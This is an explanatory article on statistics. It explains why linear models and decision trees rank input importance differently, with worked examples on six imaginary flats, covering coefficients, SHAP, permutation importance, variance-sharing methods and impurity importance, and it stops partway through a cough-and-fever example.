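# Ranking inputs by importance with linear models and decision trees, and why the rankings disagree

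## What an importance ranking is

An importance ranking orders the inputs of a prediction by how much each one matters. The inputs are the variables from which a model computes its answer. Statisticians also call them features, covariates or regressors. For example, a lender's model might take an applicant's age, income and number of open accounts and return a probability of default. To produce the ranking, a procedure gives each input an importance score and sorts the inputs by the absolute value of their scores. People often act on the order. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe a scientist who predicts disease risk from genetic profiles and takes the highest-scoring genes forward for further study, a choice that depends on the order of the genes and hardly at all on their exact scores.

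Linear models and decision trees are the simple models most often used to rank inputs by importance. When fitted to the same data, they can rank the inputs so differently that one input comes first in one list and last in the other. Whether either list is wrong depends on what each model's importance score measures.

### Two models of six flats

The table lists six imaginary flats, with two inputs (floor area and distance from the city centre) and one outcome (monthly rent). The last two columns show the rents predicted by a linear model and a small decision tree.

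| Flat | Area (m²) | Distance (km) | Rent (€) | Linear prediction (€) | Tree prediction (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 820 | 790 | 875 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 580 | 590 | 695 |
| C | 60 | 1 | 930 | 990 | 875 |
| D | 60 | 5 | 810 | 790 | 695 |
| E | 80 | 1 | 1,220 | 1,190 | 1,220 |
| F | 80 | 5 | 980 | 990 | 980 |

A linear model is a weighted sum. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, its coefficient, and adds the products to a constant. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the weights that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, and for these flats it gives

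rent = 440 + 10 × area − 50 × distance.

Each extra square metre adds €10 and each extra kilometre subtracts €50, whatever the other input's value. A new flat of 75 m², 2 km from the centre, gets 440 + 750 − 100 = €1,090.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each about one input. The tree for these flats starts with "is the area above 70 m²?" and follows either answer with "is the distance above 3 km?". This sorts the flats into four groups, and the prediction for each flat is the average rent of its group. The new flat is in the same group as flat E, so the tree predicts €1,220. As area increases, the prediction jumps at 70 m² and then stays constant from 71 to 100 m².

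The rents have a mean of €890 and a variance, or average squared distance from that mean, of 37,667. R squared, also called explained variance, measures how well a model does by the share of this variance that its predictions remove. The linear model's average squared error is 1,000, so its R squared is 1 − 1,000/37,667 = 0.973. The tree's average squared error is 5,417, which gives an R squared of 0.856.

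The covariance of two variables is the average product of their differences from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two variables follow a straight line. Rent has a correlation of 0.84 with area and −0.52 with distance, while area and distance have a correlation of zero. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) explains that when inputs are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the outcome add up to R squared. Here they are 0.708 for area and 0.265 for distance, which add up to 0.973. When inputs are correlated, this no longer holds, and simple ways of making the shares add up to R squared can produce negative shares or shares that depend on the order in which the inputs enter the model.

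### Explaining a model by itself or by a surrogate

An explainer is a simple model or procedure whose scores people offer as an explanation of a prediction or a model. Linear models and trees can serve as explainers in two ways. If a letting agency sets rents with the formula above, the coefficients describe exactly how it sets them. If the agency uses something too complicated to read, such as a neural network, an analyst can fit a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates it. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes three steps for building one: training the complicated model, running it on a second dataset and keeping its predictions, then training a readable model on that dataset with those predictions as the target.

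The surrogate's training data therefore doesn't include the real outcomes. Its ranking describes the complicated model, and only to the extent that the two models' outputs match, a property called fidelity. If fidelity is low, the ranking describes little more than the surrogate itself.

An importance score can also be global, summarising an input's role over all cases, or local, describing its role in one case. LIME, a widely used local method, samples artificial cases around that case, runs the complicated model on them and fits a linear surrogate to the results. Goldwasser and Hooker note that analysts may read a linear surrogate's coefficients as importance scores, whether the surrogate is local or global.

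### Two scores that work for any model

Coefficients are specific to linear models, and split-based scores are specific to trees. Permutation importance and SHAP values apply to both, so they can be used to compare the two models' rankings under the same scoring rule.

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles one input's values among the cases. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of trees, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended it to any prediction model. In the notation of Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, the score of input $j$ is

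$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $Y$ the outcome, $L$ the error measure, $X_{-j}$ the other inputs and $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled one. A single shuffle is a matter of luck, so LMU Munich's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides, recommends repeating it and averaging. Over all possible shuffles of the six flats, with squared error, the scores are:

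| Model | Area | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53,333 | 20,000 |
| Tree | 44,500 | 20,400 |

Both models rank area first. Fisher and colleagues divide the error after shuffling by the original error, whereas the formula above subtracts the original error. This doesn't change the order of inputs within one model, because they all share the same original error, but it affects comparisons between models a good deal. Shuffling area multiplies the linear model's error by 54 and the tree's by only 9, mostly because the linear model's original error was so small.

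By Fisher and colleagues' result, the permutation importance of input 1 in a linear model with two inputs and squared error is $2\beta_1[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,X_1) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)]$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the coefficients. This score depends on covariances as well as on the coefficient, so *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) treats coefficient size and permutation importance as different measures even within one linear model.

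SHAP values divide a single prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where the Shapley value shares a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the average prediction, as if no input were known, then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. A step's size can depend on what came before it, so the SHAP value averages over every possible order:

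$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the number of inputs and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known.

For flat E, the tree's expected prediction starts at €890. Revealing the area first moves it to 1,100, and adding the distance moves it to 1,220. In the other order, distance moves it to 990 and area adds the remaining 230. Area therefore gets the average of 210 and 230, which is 220, and distance gets the average of 120 and 100, which is 110. The two shares add up to the gap between 890 and 1,220, as SHAP values always do. In a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, and each share is the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, which gives 10 × (80 − 60) = 200 for area and −50 × (1 − 3) = 100 for distance.

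SHAP values are local, meaning they apply to a single case, and a local ranking can differ from the global one. Flat C has the average area, so the linear model gives its area a SHAP value of zero and its distance a value of 100. The global ranking usually comes from averaging the absolute SHAP values over all cases, which gives 133 for area and 100 for distance.

The formula doesn't specify how to treat an unknown input. The marginal version fills in the missing values by drawing from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws only values that fit the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use a linear model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3, where each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,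 and score a case in which every input equals 1. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, both versions give scores of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third inputs have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional scores become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal scores don't change. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the marginal version routinely evaluates combinations of values that never occur in practice, and that any error in the estimated distribution of the data carries over into the conditional scores.

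### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. It equals 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties it comes to $1 - 6\sum d^2 / [n(n^2-1)]$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d$ the difference between an input's two ranks. Suppose the flats had five inputs and two explainers ranked them like this:

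| Input | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Distance | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Age of building | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Floor | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Balcony | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/120 = 0, even though four of the five inputs keep their order relative to one another and only one falls from first to last. Swapping only the first two inputs lowers the correlation much less, to 0.9, although it changes which input ranks first.

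### Three questions behind the word "important"

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) credits Jiang and Owen with separating three notions of importance: an input's impact on the model's output, its contribution to predictive accuracy, and its causal effect on the outcome. Slightly more broadly, an input can matter because the fitted model uses it, because it carries information about the outcome, or because altering it would change the outcome. Zhao and Hastie place suitably scaled linear coefficients under impact on the output, and the usual tree score, the total fall in impurity (how mixed the outcomes are within a group), under contribution to accuracy. If they are right, a linear ranking and a tree ranking can differ even when neither contains a mistake. These two notions can overlap, though. Among the six flats, where the inputs are uncorrelated, the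 linear coefficients also determine how much of R squared each input accounts for.

An input can carry information about an outcome even if the model doesn't use it, and marginal and conditional SHAP score such an input differently. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people in a US health survey to predict death within five years from four inputs, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it a positive share of the importance because it correlates with inputs the model includes. Zero is the right answer for someone asking about the model, such as an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan. Chen and colleagues also took a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's top-ranked inputs to their average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much further under the marginal ranking than under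 the conditional one.

A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug response cares little about any one model. Chen and colleagues also simulated this case, using a sparse linear model and 1,000 genes, 40 of them causal, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the causal genes than the marginal ranking did. They call the marginal scores "true to the model" and the conditional ones "true to the data".

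Permutation importance can mislead in the same way if someone reads it as evidence that an input carries information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues construct a model that subtracts one input from an exact copy of itself, where both are unrelated to the outcome. Before shuffling, the prediction is always zero. Shuffling one copy breaks the cancellation and triples the squared error. That input then gets a high score because the model depends on it, even though it carries no information about the outcome.

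An input can be informative on its own or only in combination with other inputs. Ewald and colleagues show the difference with small examples. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two coins land differently, neither coin alone helps to predict it, but the two together determine it. If one input determines the outcome and a second is a noisy copy of the first, the copy is informative alone but adds nothing once the first is known. A doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, or which ones a clinic can stop measuring without losing accuracy. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single score can measure both.

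They also show the confusion this causes on a real dataset of bicycle rentals over 731 days. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time, ranks the inputs of a random forest with an R squared of 0.90 differently from retraining the forest without each input in turn. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data are in the top six both times, but in different positions. Shuffling leaves the forest unchanged, whereas retraining lets a new forest recover some of the lost information from the remaining inputs.

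A model can predict an outcome well without showing whether changing an input would change the outcome, which is a causal question. Zhao and Hastie give the example of students whose grades depend on their hours of study. A teacher can use regression to estimate hours from grades quite well, but raising a student's grade will not change how long the student studied. They also describe a rule-learning program that found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because the hospital sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A ranking from that model could place asthma high, with a sign that suggests protection, and a hospital that acted on it would withdraw care from the patients who needed it most.

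Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, conclude that importance can mean several related questions, none of which is the right one in every case. The causal question requires the most from the data. Sarpong and Commey observe that importance scores are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which analysts rarely state.

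## How a linear model scores its inputs

The shortest route from a linear model to a ranking is to fit it by least squares, drop the signs of the coefficients and sort them. With two inputs, the fit that minimises the squared errors has the coefficient

$$\beta_1 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,X_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(Y,X_2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)^2},$$

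and the same formula with the subscripts swapped gives $\beta_2$. Area and distance have a covariance of zero among the six flats, so each coefficient reduces to a covariance divided by a variance: 2,667/267 = 10 for area and −200/4 = −50 for distance. Sorted by size, distance comes first. Yet area accounts for 0.708 of the R squared and distance for only 0.265.

A coefficient is the change in the prediction when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn software library, fits a linear model to wages from a 1985 US survey of 534 people. Wages rise with age in these data, but age has a negative coefficient because the coefficient compares people of different ages who have the same education and experience. Hardly any such people exist, because experience in these data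 is almost exactly age minus years of education minus six.

### Raw coefficients depend on units

If the letting agency records distance in metres, every distance value becomes a thousand times larger and its coefficient a thousand times smaller, at −0.05. The predicted rents don't change, but distance falls from first to last in the ranking, and area now comes first with a coefficient of 10.

Changing the unit from kilometres to metres doesn't affect the tree. A split at 3 km becomes a split at 3,000 m, which sorts the flats into the same groups, so any score computed from those groups stays the same. Permutation importance ranks area first for the tree. The linear model's raw coefficients therefore give the reverse of the tree's ranking when distance is in kilometres, and the same ranking when it is in metres.

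Raw coefficients are easier to compare when the inputs share a meaningful unit, but the ranking still depends on which unit is chosen. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, imagines a regression in which each apple eaten per week lowers the yearly number of doctor's visits by 1.5 and each orange by 0.25. Apples therefore have the larger effect per piece of fruit. If an apple costs 50 cents and an orange 5 cents, however, a dollar buys two apples, which lower the number of visits by 3, or twenty oranges, which lower it by 5, so oranges have the larger effect per dollar. Both comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions.

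### Standardised coefficients

The usual repair is to measure each input in standard deviations. The standardised coefficient is

$$\beta_j^{\text{st}} = \beta_j\,\frac{s_j}{s_Y},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the input and $s_Y$ that of the outcome. For the flats it comes to 10 × 16.3/194 = 0.84 for area and −50 × 2/194 = −0.52 for distance. Switching to metres multiplies $s_j$ by a thousand and divides $\beta_j$ by a thousand, so the score stays put. Dividing by $s_Y$ has no effect on the ranking, since all inputs share it.

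Multiplying each coefficient by its input's standard deviation can change a ranking a lot. In the wage model, union membership has the largest raw coefficient, but after scaling, experience, age and education rank highest, with scores of about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.14 in absolute value, against less than 0.05 for union membership. Age has a much larger standard deviation than union membership because ages in the survey run from 18 to 64, while a person either belongs to a union or doesn't.

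However, the standardised coefficient also depends on how widely the input varies in the sample. King shows this with three observations, in which the input is 2, 4 and 4 and the outcome is 5, 5 and 6. The slope is 0.25 and the standardised coefficient is 0.50. A fourth observation with an input of 20 and an outcome of 9.5 lies exactly on the fitted line, so the slope stays at 0.25, but the standardised coefficient rises to 0.98. A change in an input's spread can also reverse a ranking. If half the agency's flats were 11 km from the centre instead of 5, the standard deviation of distance would be 5 instead of 2. Under the same pricing formula, one standard deviation of distance would be worth €250 and one of area €163, so distance would rank first.

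King concludes that standardising adds no information that could make incomparable inputs comparable. In the same year, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) criticised the practice in epidemiology in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, relays Bring's different objection that the scaling uses an input's spread across the whole sample, while the coefficient describes a change with the other inputs fixed, when the input may vary much less. Grömping agrees with Bring. She also reports that the political scientist Christopher Achen considers raw coefficients the right measure of theoretical importance where a natural scale exists.

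These objections are strongest when someone reads the score as the strength of an effect. The dependence on spread is appropriate when the question is only which input accounts for more of the variation in this model's predictions on this sample, because an input that barely varies can't account for much variation. The ranking then describes both the model and the sample, and it may not carry over to another city.

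### t-statistics

Regression software prints a t-statistic beside each coefficient, and many people rank by that. It divides the coefficient by its standard error, an estimate of how much the coefficient would vary from one sample to another. The linear model's squared errors for the flats add up to 6,000. Dividing by 3 (six flats minus three fitted numbers) gives an error variance of 2,000. With uncorrelated inputs, the standard error is the square root of this variance divided by the input's summed squared distance from its mean:

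- area: √(2,000/1,600) = 1.12, so t = 10/1.12 = 8.9
- distance: √(2,000/24) = 9.13, so t = −50/9.13 = −5.5

Units also cancel in a t-statistic, but it measures how clearly the data separate a coefficient from zero, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. If someone entered every flat twice, the coefficients would stay at 10 and −50, but the t-statistics would grow in magnitude to 15.5 and −9.5.

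*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls the absolute t-statistic a natural choice for linear models, though less useful when an input appears in several terms. For example, a model with both area and area squared has two t-statistics for area and no obvious way to combine them. Grömping considers some of the importance scores in a popular R package unreasonable, including absolute t-statistics. But ranking by absolute t is the same as ranking by how much R squared falls when the analyst leaves out each input in turn and refits the model, so it suits someone deciding which measurement to stop collecting.

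### Scores for a single case

The simplest way to score an input's importance to one prediction is to multiply its coefficient by its value. Flat C is 60 m² and 1 km from the centre, so its predicted rent is 440 + 600 − 50 = €990. The 600 comes from area and the −50 from distance, so area looks twelve times as important. Achen's "level importance" multiplies the coefficient by the input's average value instead, which gives 600 for area and −150 for distance.

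This product depends on where the scale has its zero, though not on the units. Suppose the model also included the year of construction, with a coefficient of €1 per year. The product would be about €2,000 for nearly every flat, more than any of the rents, and a lower constant would offset it. If the agency recorded the building's age instead, the product would shrink to a few dozen euros, but the predictions would stay the same.

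Subtracting the mean removes this problem. The local contribution $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient and $\bar x_j$ the input's mean, compares the case with an average one.

| Score for flat C | Starting point | Area | Distance | Prediction | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient × value | 440 | 600 | −50 | 990 | Area |
| Coefficient × (value − mean) | 890 | 0 | 100 | 990 | Distance |

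So two scores from the same model rank the same flat's two inputs in opposite orders. The first score breaks down the difference between the flat's rent and that of an imaginary flat of 0 m² in the very centre, which few tenants would want explained. The second breaks down the difference between the flat's rent and the average rent.

The local contribution is also the model's marginal SHAP value, because the expected prediction with only the inputs in set $S$ known is

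$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i \bar x_i,$$

with $b$ the constant. Revealing input $j$ replaces $w_j \bar x_j$ with $w_j x_j$ and leaves everything else alone. The step is $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$ whatever came before it, so averaging over orders changes nothing. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula for independent inputs. Chen and colleagues give it for marginal SHAP without that condition, while the conditional version needs a separate expectation for every subset of inputs. Lundberg and Lee state the starting point as $b$ instead of the average prediction, which is right only if the means contribute nothing.

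The global score, the mean absolute SHAP value, is then the absolute coefficient times the input's mean absolute distance from its mean. This resembles a standardised coefficient, but the two can rank inputs differently even when the inputs are independent. Suppose one flat in twenty has a roof terrace, which adds €400, and half the flats have a balcony, which adds €150. The standard deviations are 0.218 and 0.5, so the terrace ranks higher by standardised coefficient, €87 to €75 before dividing by $s_Y$. The mean absolute distances are 0.095 and 0.5, so the balcony ranks higher by mean absolute SHAP value, €75 to €38. The rankings differ because the standard deviation squares the distances, which gives more weight to a rare, large effect.

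### Sharing out R squared

Another family of scores divides the explained variance among the inputs. When the inputs are independent, there is little choice in how to divide it. For this case, *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) derives a share for each input equal to its squared coefficient times its variance. For the flats, these shares divide R squared exactly as the squared correlations do.

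When inputs are correlated, the R squared an input adds depends on which inputs are already in the model. LMG, which takes its name from Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980, averages the added R squared over all orders of entry:

$$\mathrm{LMG}_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{\pi}\big[R^2(S_j(\pi) \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S_j(\pi))\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders and $S_j(\pi)$ is the set of inputs that enter before $j$. This is the Shapley formula again, with R squared in place of the expected prediction. PMVD (proportional marginal variance decomposition), which Barry Feldman proposed, averages the same quantities but gives more weight to orders in which the inputs that explain most come first.

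In a larger imaginary sample, area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.5. Each has a variance of 1, their coefficients are 2 and 1 respectively, and the error variance is 3. The outcome's variance is 4 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 10, where the 2 comes from the correlation, so R squared is 0.7. With two inputs, PMVD's weight for an order is the first input's squared coefficient times its variance, divided by the sum of that product for both inputs. The order that starts with area therefore has a weight of 4/5.

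| | Area | Rooms | PMVD weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added R², area first | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0.8 |
| Added R², rooms first | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.2 |
| LMG share | 0.4625 | 0.2375 | |
| PMVD share | 0.56 | 0.14 | |

Both methods divide the full 0.7 among the inputs, but LMG divides it more evenly. They differ most when an input has a coefficient of zero. PMVD always gives that input no share, whereas LMG gives it a share if it correlates with an input the model uses. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, defends LMG on this point. An input can have a zero coefficient because it affects the outcome only through other inputs in the model, or because it is a by-product of those inputs and has no effect on the outcome. It should get no share only in the second case. The regression looks the same in both cases, so she prefers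 LMG for causal questions, but warns that neither method replaces a causal model. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) makes a similar distinction, with LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction.

Both methods take too long to compute when there are many inputs. LMG requires fitting $2^p - 1$ models for $p$ inputs, which is 1,023 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty (Chang and Chen, 2025, *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*). In *Variance-based importance measures for high-dimensional linear model via Johnson indices*, Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025) could not compute either score for all 79 inputs in a dataset of house sales in Ames, Iowa. A faster substitute, Johnson's relative weights, replaces the inputs with the closest possible set of uncorrelated ones, measures how much of the output's variance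 each of those explains, and divides these amounts among the original inputs according to their squared correlations with the uncorrelated ones. The results match LMG exactly for two inputs and are usually close for more.

Grömping's 2015 review compares the scores on real data, a linear model of fertility in 182 Swiss provinces in 1888. These are the rankings:

| Input | Raw coefficient | Standardised | t-statistic | LMG | PMVD |
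|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Army exam results | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agricultural work | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Catholic population | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Infant mortality | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five inputs are percentages, so units can't explain the differences. Education comes first under every score, but the raw and t-statistic rankings have a rank correlation of only 0.2. LMG and PMVD give the same order but different shares of the explained variance, with education getting 46% under LMG and 64% under PMVD. A ranking of a linear model's inputs is therefore incomplete without the name of the score used.

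### Logistic regression and penalised models

Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the weighted sum to predict the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. With a coefficient of 0.69, raising the input by one unit doubles the odds. That raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 1% only to about 2%, so the same coefficient can change the predicted probability by different amounts. The closed-form SHAP value still holds for the log-odds, but not for the probability. Variance sharing needs another measure of fit in place of ordinary R squared, and Grömping describes a version of LMG, called hierarchical partitioning, that accepts any such measure. Iooss's *VIM* function, part of an R package, offers LMG and PMVD with a logistic option.

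Ridge and lasso regression add a penalty for large coefficients to the least-squares criterion. Ridge penalises the squares of the coefficients and shrinks them towards zero, while lasso penalises their absolute values and can set some to exactly zero. With either penalty, changing an input's units can change the predictions as well as the coefficients. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025) gives closed forms for uncorrelated inputs, which can be applied to the flats. When distance is in kilometres, a ridge penalty of 24 cuts its coefficient from −50 to −1,200/(24 + 24) = −25. The same penalty has almost no effect in metres, because the coefficient is already tiny. A lasso penalty of 1,200 removes distance from the model in kilometres but barely changes its coefficient in metres.

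Analysts therefore usually rescale the inputs before fitting, but the choice of scaling also affects the ranking. Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four real datasets, once after dividing each input by its standard deviation and once after dividing by its largest absolute value. On one of them, a chemical dataset called triazines, the five inputs with the largest coefficients under the first scaling all had coefficients of zero under the second. With yes-or-no inputs, even after division by the standard deviation, the lasso shrinks the coefficient of a rare feature, such as the roof terrace, more than that of a common one with the same effect. Dividing by the variance instead removes this bias but makes the estimates noisier.

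## How a decision tree scores its inputs

A linear model has one coefficient for each input, but a decision tree may split on an input several times or not at all. A tree's importance scores are therefore computed from its splits, and they depend on how the fitting algorithm chose them.

### Growing the tree

The usual algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. It works as follows:

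1. Put all training cases in one group, the root.
2. Try every input and every threshold midway between two neighbouring values, and measure how far each split lowers the impurity.
3. Keep the split with the largest fall.
4. Repeat within each part until a stopping rule applies. The final groups are the leaves.

For a numerical outcome, impurity is the variance within a group. The six flats offer few enough splits to list them all:

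| Group | Split | Fall in variance within the group |
|---|---|---|
| All six flats | Area at 50 m² | 18,050 |
| All six flats | Area at 70 m² | 22,050 |
| All six flats | Distance at 3 km | 10,000 |
| Four smaller flats | Area at 50 m² | 7,225 |
| Four smaller flats | Distance at 3 km | 8,100 |
| Two largest flats | Distance at 3 km | 14,400 |

The best split in the first round is on area at 70 m², and the best splits in the other two rounds are on distance, which gives the tree shown at the start. Among the four smaller flats, the best split on area is only slightly worse than the best split on distance, but area gets no credit there.

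CART is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step without checking whether a worse one would allow better splits later. Finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method, so practical algorithms make locally good choices instead, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* explains.

Stopping rules vary between programs. By default, the R package rpart does not split a group with fewer than 20 cases, create a leaf with fewer than 7, or make a split that raises R squared by less than 0.01, according to its manual, *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2026). Under these defaults, six flats are too few for even one split, so neither input would get a score.

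### The Gini index

For outcomes that are classes, such as yes or no, the usual impurity measure is the Gini index,

$$G = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group's cases in class $k$. With two classes it equals $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. It is also the chance of mislabelling a random case from the group with a label drawn at random from the same group.

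*An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2023) shows why counting errors is a poor way to score a split. Suppose 80% of a group belong to class 1, and a split produces one part with 54% in class 1 and another with 100%. The best guess is still class 1 in both parts, so the number of errors doesn't change, even though the split has isolated a pure group. The Gini index does change, falling from 0.32 to 0.22.

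### Impurity importance

Impurity importance, or MDI (mean decrease in impurity), adds up the falls from all the splits on an input and weights each by the share of cases that reach it:

$$\mathrm{MDI}_j = \sum_{t \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\Big[H(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}H(t_L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}H(t_R)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the impurity, $n$ is the number of training cases, and $n_t$ is the number that reach node $t$. The split divides those cases into two parts, $t_L$ and $t_R$, with $n_L$ and $n_R$ cases. For the flats, area scores 22,050 from its single split. Distance scores 4/6 × 8,100 + 2/6 × 14,400 = 10,200.

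The calculation is the same with the Gini index. Suppose a tree is built on 100 cases, 50 of them positive, and splits first on input A, then on B in one branch and C in the other. The root's impurity is 0.5. The split on A produces a group of 60 with an impurity of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 and a group of 40 with an impurity of 2 × 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.219. Weighting these by each group's share of the cases, 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.225 and 0.0875.

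| Input | Group it splits | Resulting groups | Weighted impurity before | Weighted impurity after | Fall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (50 positive) | 60 (45 positive), 40 (5 positive) | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 44% |
| B | 60 (45 positive) | 40 (all positive), 20 (5 positive) | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 35% |
| C | 40 (5 positive) | 35 (none positive), 5 (all positive) | 0.0875 | 0 | 0.0875 | 21% |

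The split on B lowers the impurity of its group by 0.25, more than the split on A does, but B ranks second because only 60 of the 100 cases reach that split.

The choice of impurity measure can also change the ranking. Therneau and Atkinson note that with two classes, the Gini index and its main alternative, entropy ($-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$), nearly always lead to the same split. But they can score the same splits differently. In this tree, the weighted falls in entropy, using base-2 logarithms, are 0.296 for A, 0.325 for B and 0.217 for C, so B overtakes A although every prediction stays the same.

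Pruning also changes the scores. The software grows a large tree and then cuts back the splits that contribute least. Scikit-learn's version adds a penalty for each leaf to the impurity left in the tree and keeps the subtree with the lowest total. A penalty of 0.1 per leaf removes the split on C, because that split lowers the impurity by only 0.0875. C's score drops to zero, and the shares of A and B rise to 56% and 44%.

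### What the scores add up to

The three falls add up to 0.425, which is the root's impurity of 0.5 less the 0.075 that remains in the leaves. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proves the general rule. With variance as the impurity,

$$\sum_j \mathrm{MDI}_j = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the tree's prediction for case $i$. The scores add up to the outcome's variance less the tree's training error. The proof is a cancellation. Every node between the root and the leaves enters the sum twice, with a minus sign as a part produced by one split and with a plus sign as the group divided by the next. Only the root and the leaves remain.

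For the flats, area reduces the variance by 22,050 and distance reduces it by 10,200. Together they remove 32,250 of the total variance of 37,667, leaving 5,417 unexplained. Dividing each reduction by the total variance splits the tree's R squared of 0.856 into 0.585 for area and 0.271 for distance. The linear model's shares were 0.708 for area and 0.265 for distance. *Local MDI+* (2025) uses the link between impurity importance and R squared to extend impurity importance to single cases.

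The error in the identity is the training error, which a large enough tree can reduce to zero. *Just add noise* (2026) shows that if every leaf is pure, the scores add up to the whole impurity of the root, including any part that is only noise. Splitting the six flats until each has its own leaf adds 5,417 to area's score and nothing to distance's, because area is the only input left to split on. Scornet advises never using the scores of a fully grown tree.

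Most users don't see these totals because scikit-learn divides the scores by their sum and rpart's summary rescales them to add up to 100. The rescaled scores look the same whether a tree explains 2% of the variance or 86%, so the analyst needs to check the fit separately.

MDI also doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. A split that sends shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$ of a group to parts with mean outcomes $\bar y_L$ and $\bar y_R$ lowers the variance by $\pi(1-\pi)(\bar y_L - \bar y_R)^2$, which is the same whichever part has the higher mean. Area raises rents and distance lowers them, but both have positive scores, so a reader has to look at the leaves to find the direction. Often no single direction would be correct anyway, because an input can raise the prediction in one branch and lower it in another.

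### The order of the splits

The identity fixes the sum of the scores but not how the tree divides it among the inputs. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give an example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with four equally large groups of patients, one for each combination of cough and fever. The predicted risk is 0 for patients without a cough, 10 for those with only a cough, and 90 for those with both symptoms. A cough therefore adds 10 to the risk if the patient has no fever and 90 if the patient has one. A fever adds 0 without a cough and 80 with one.

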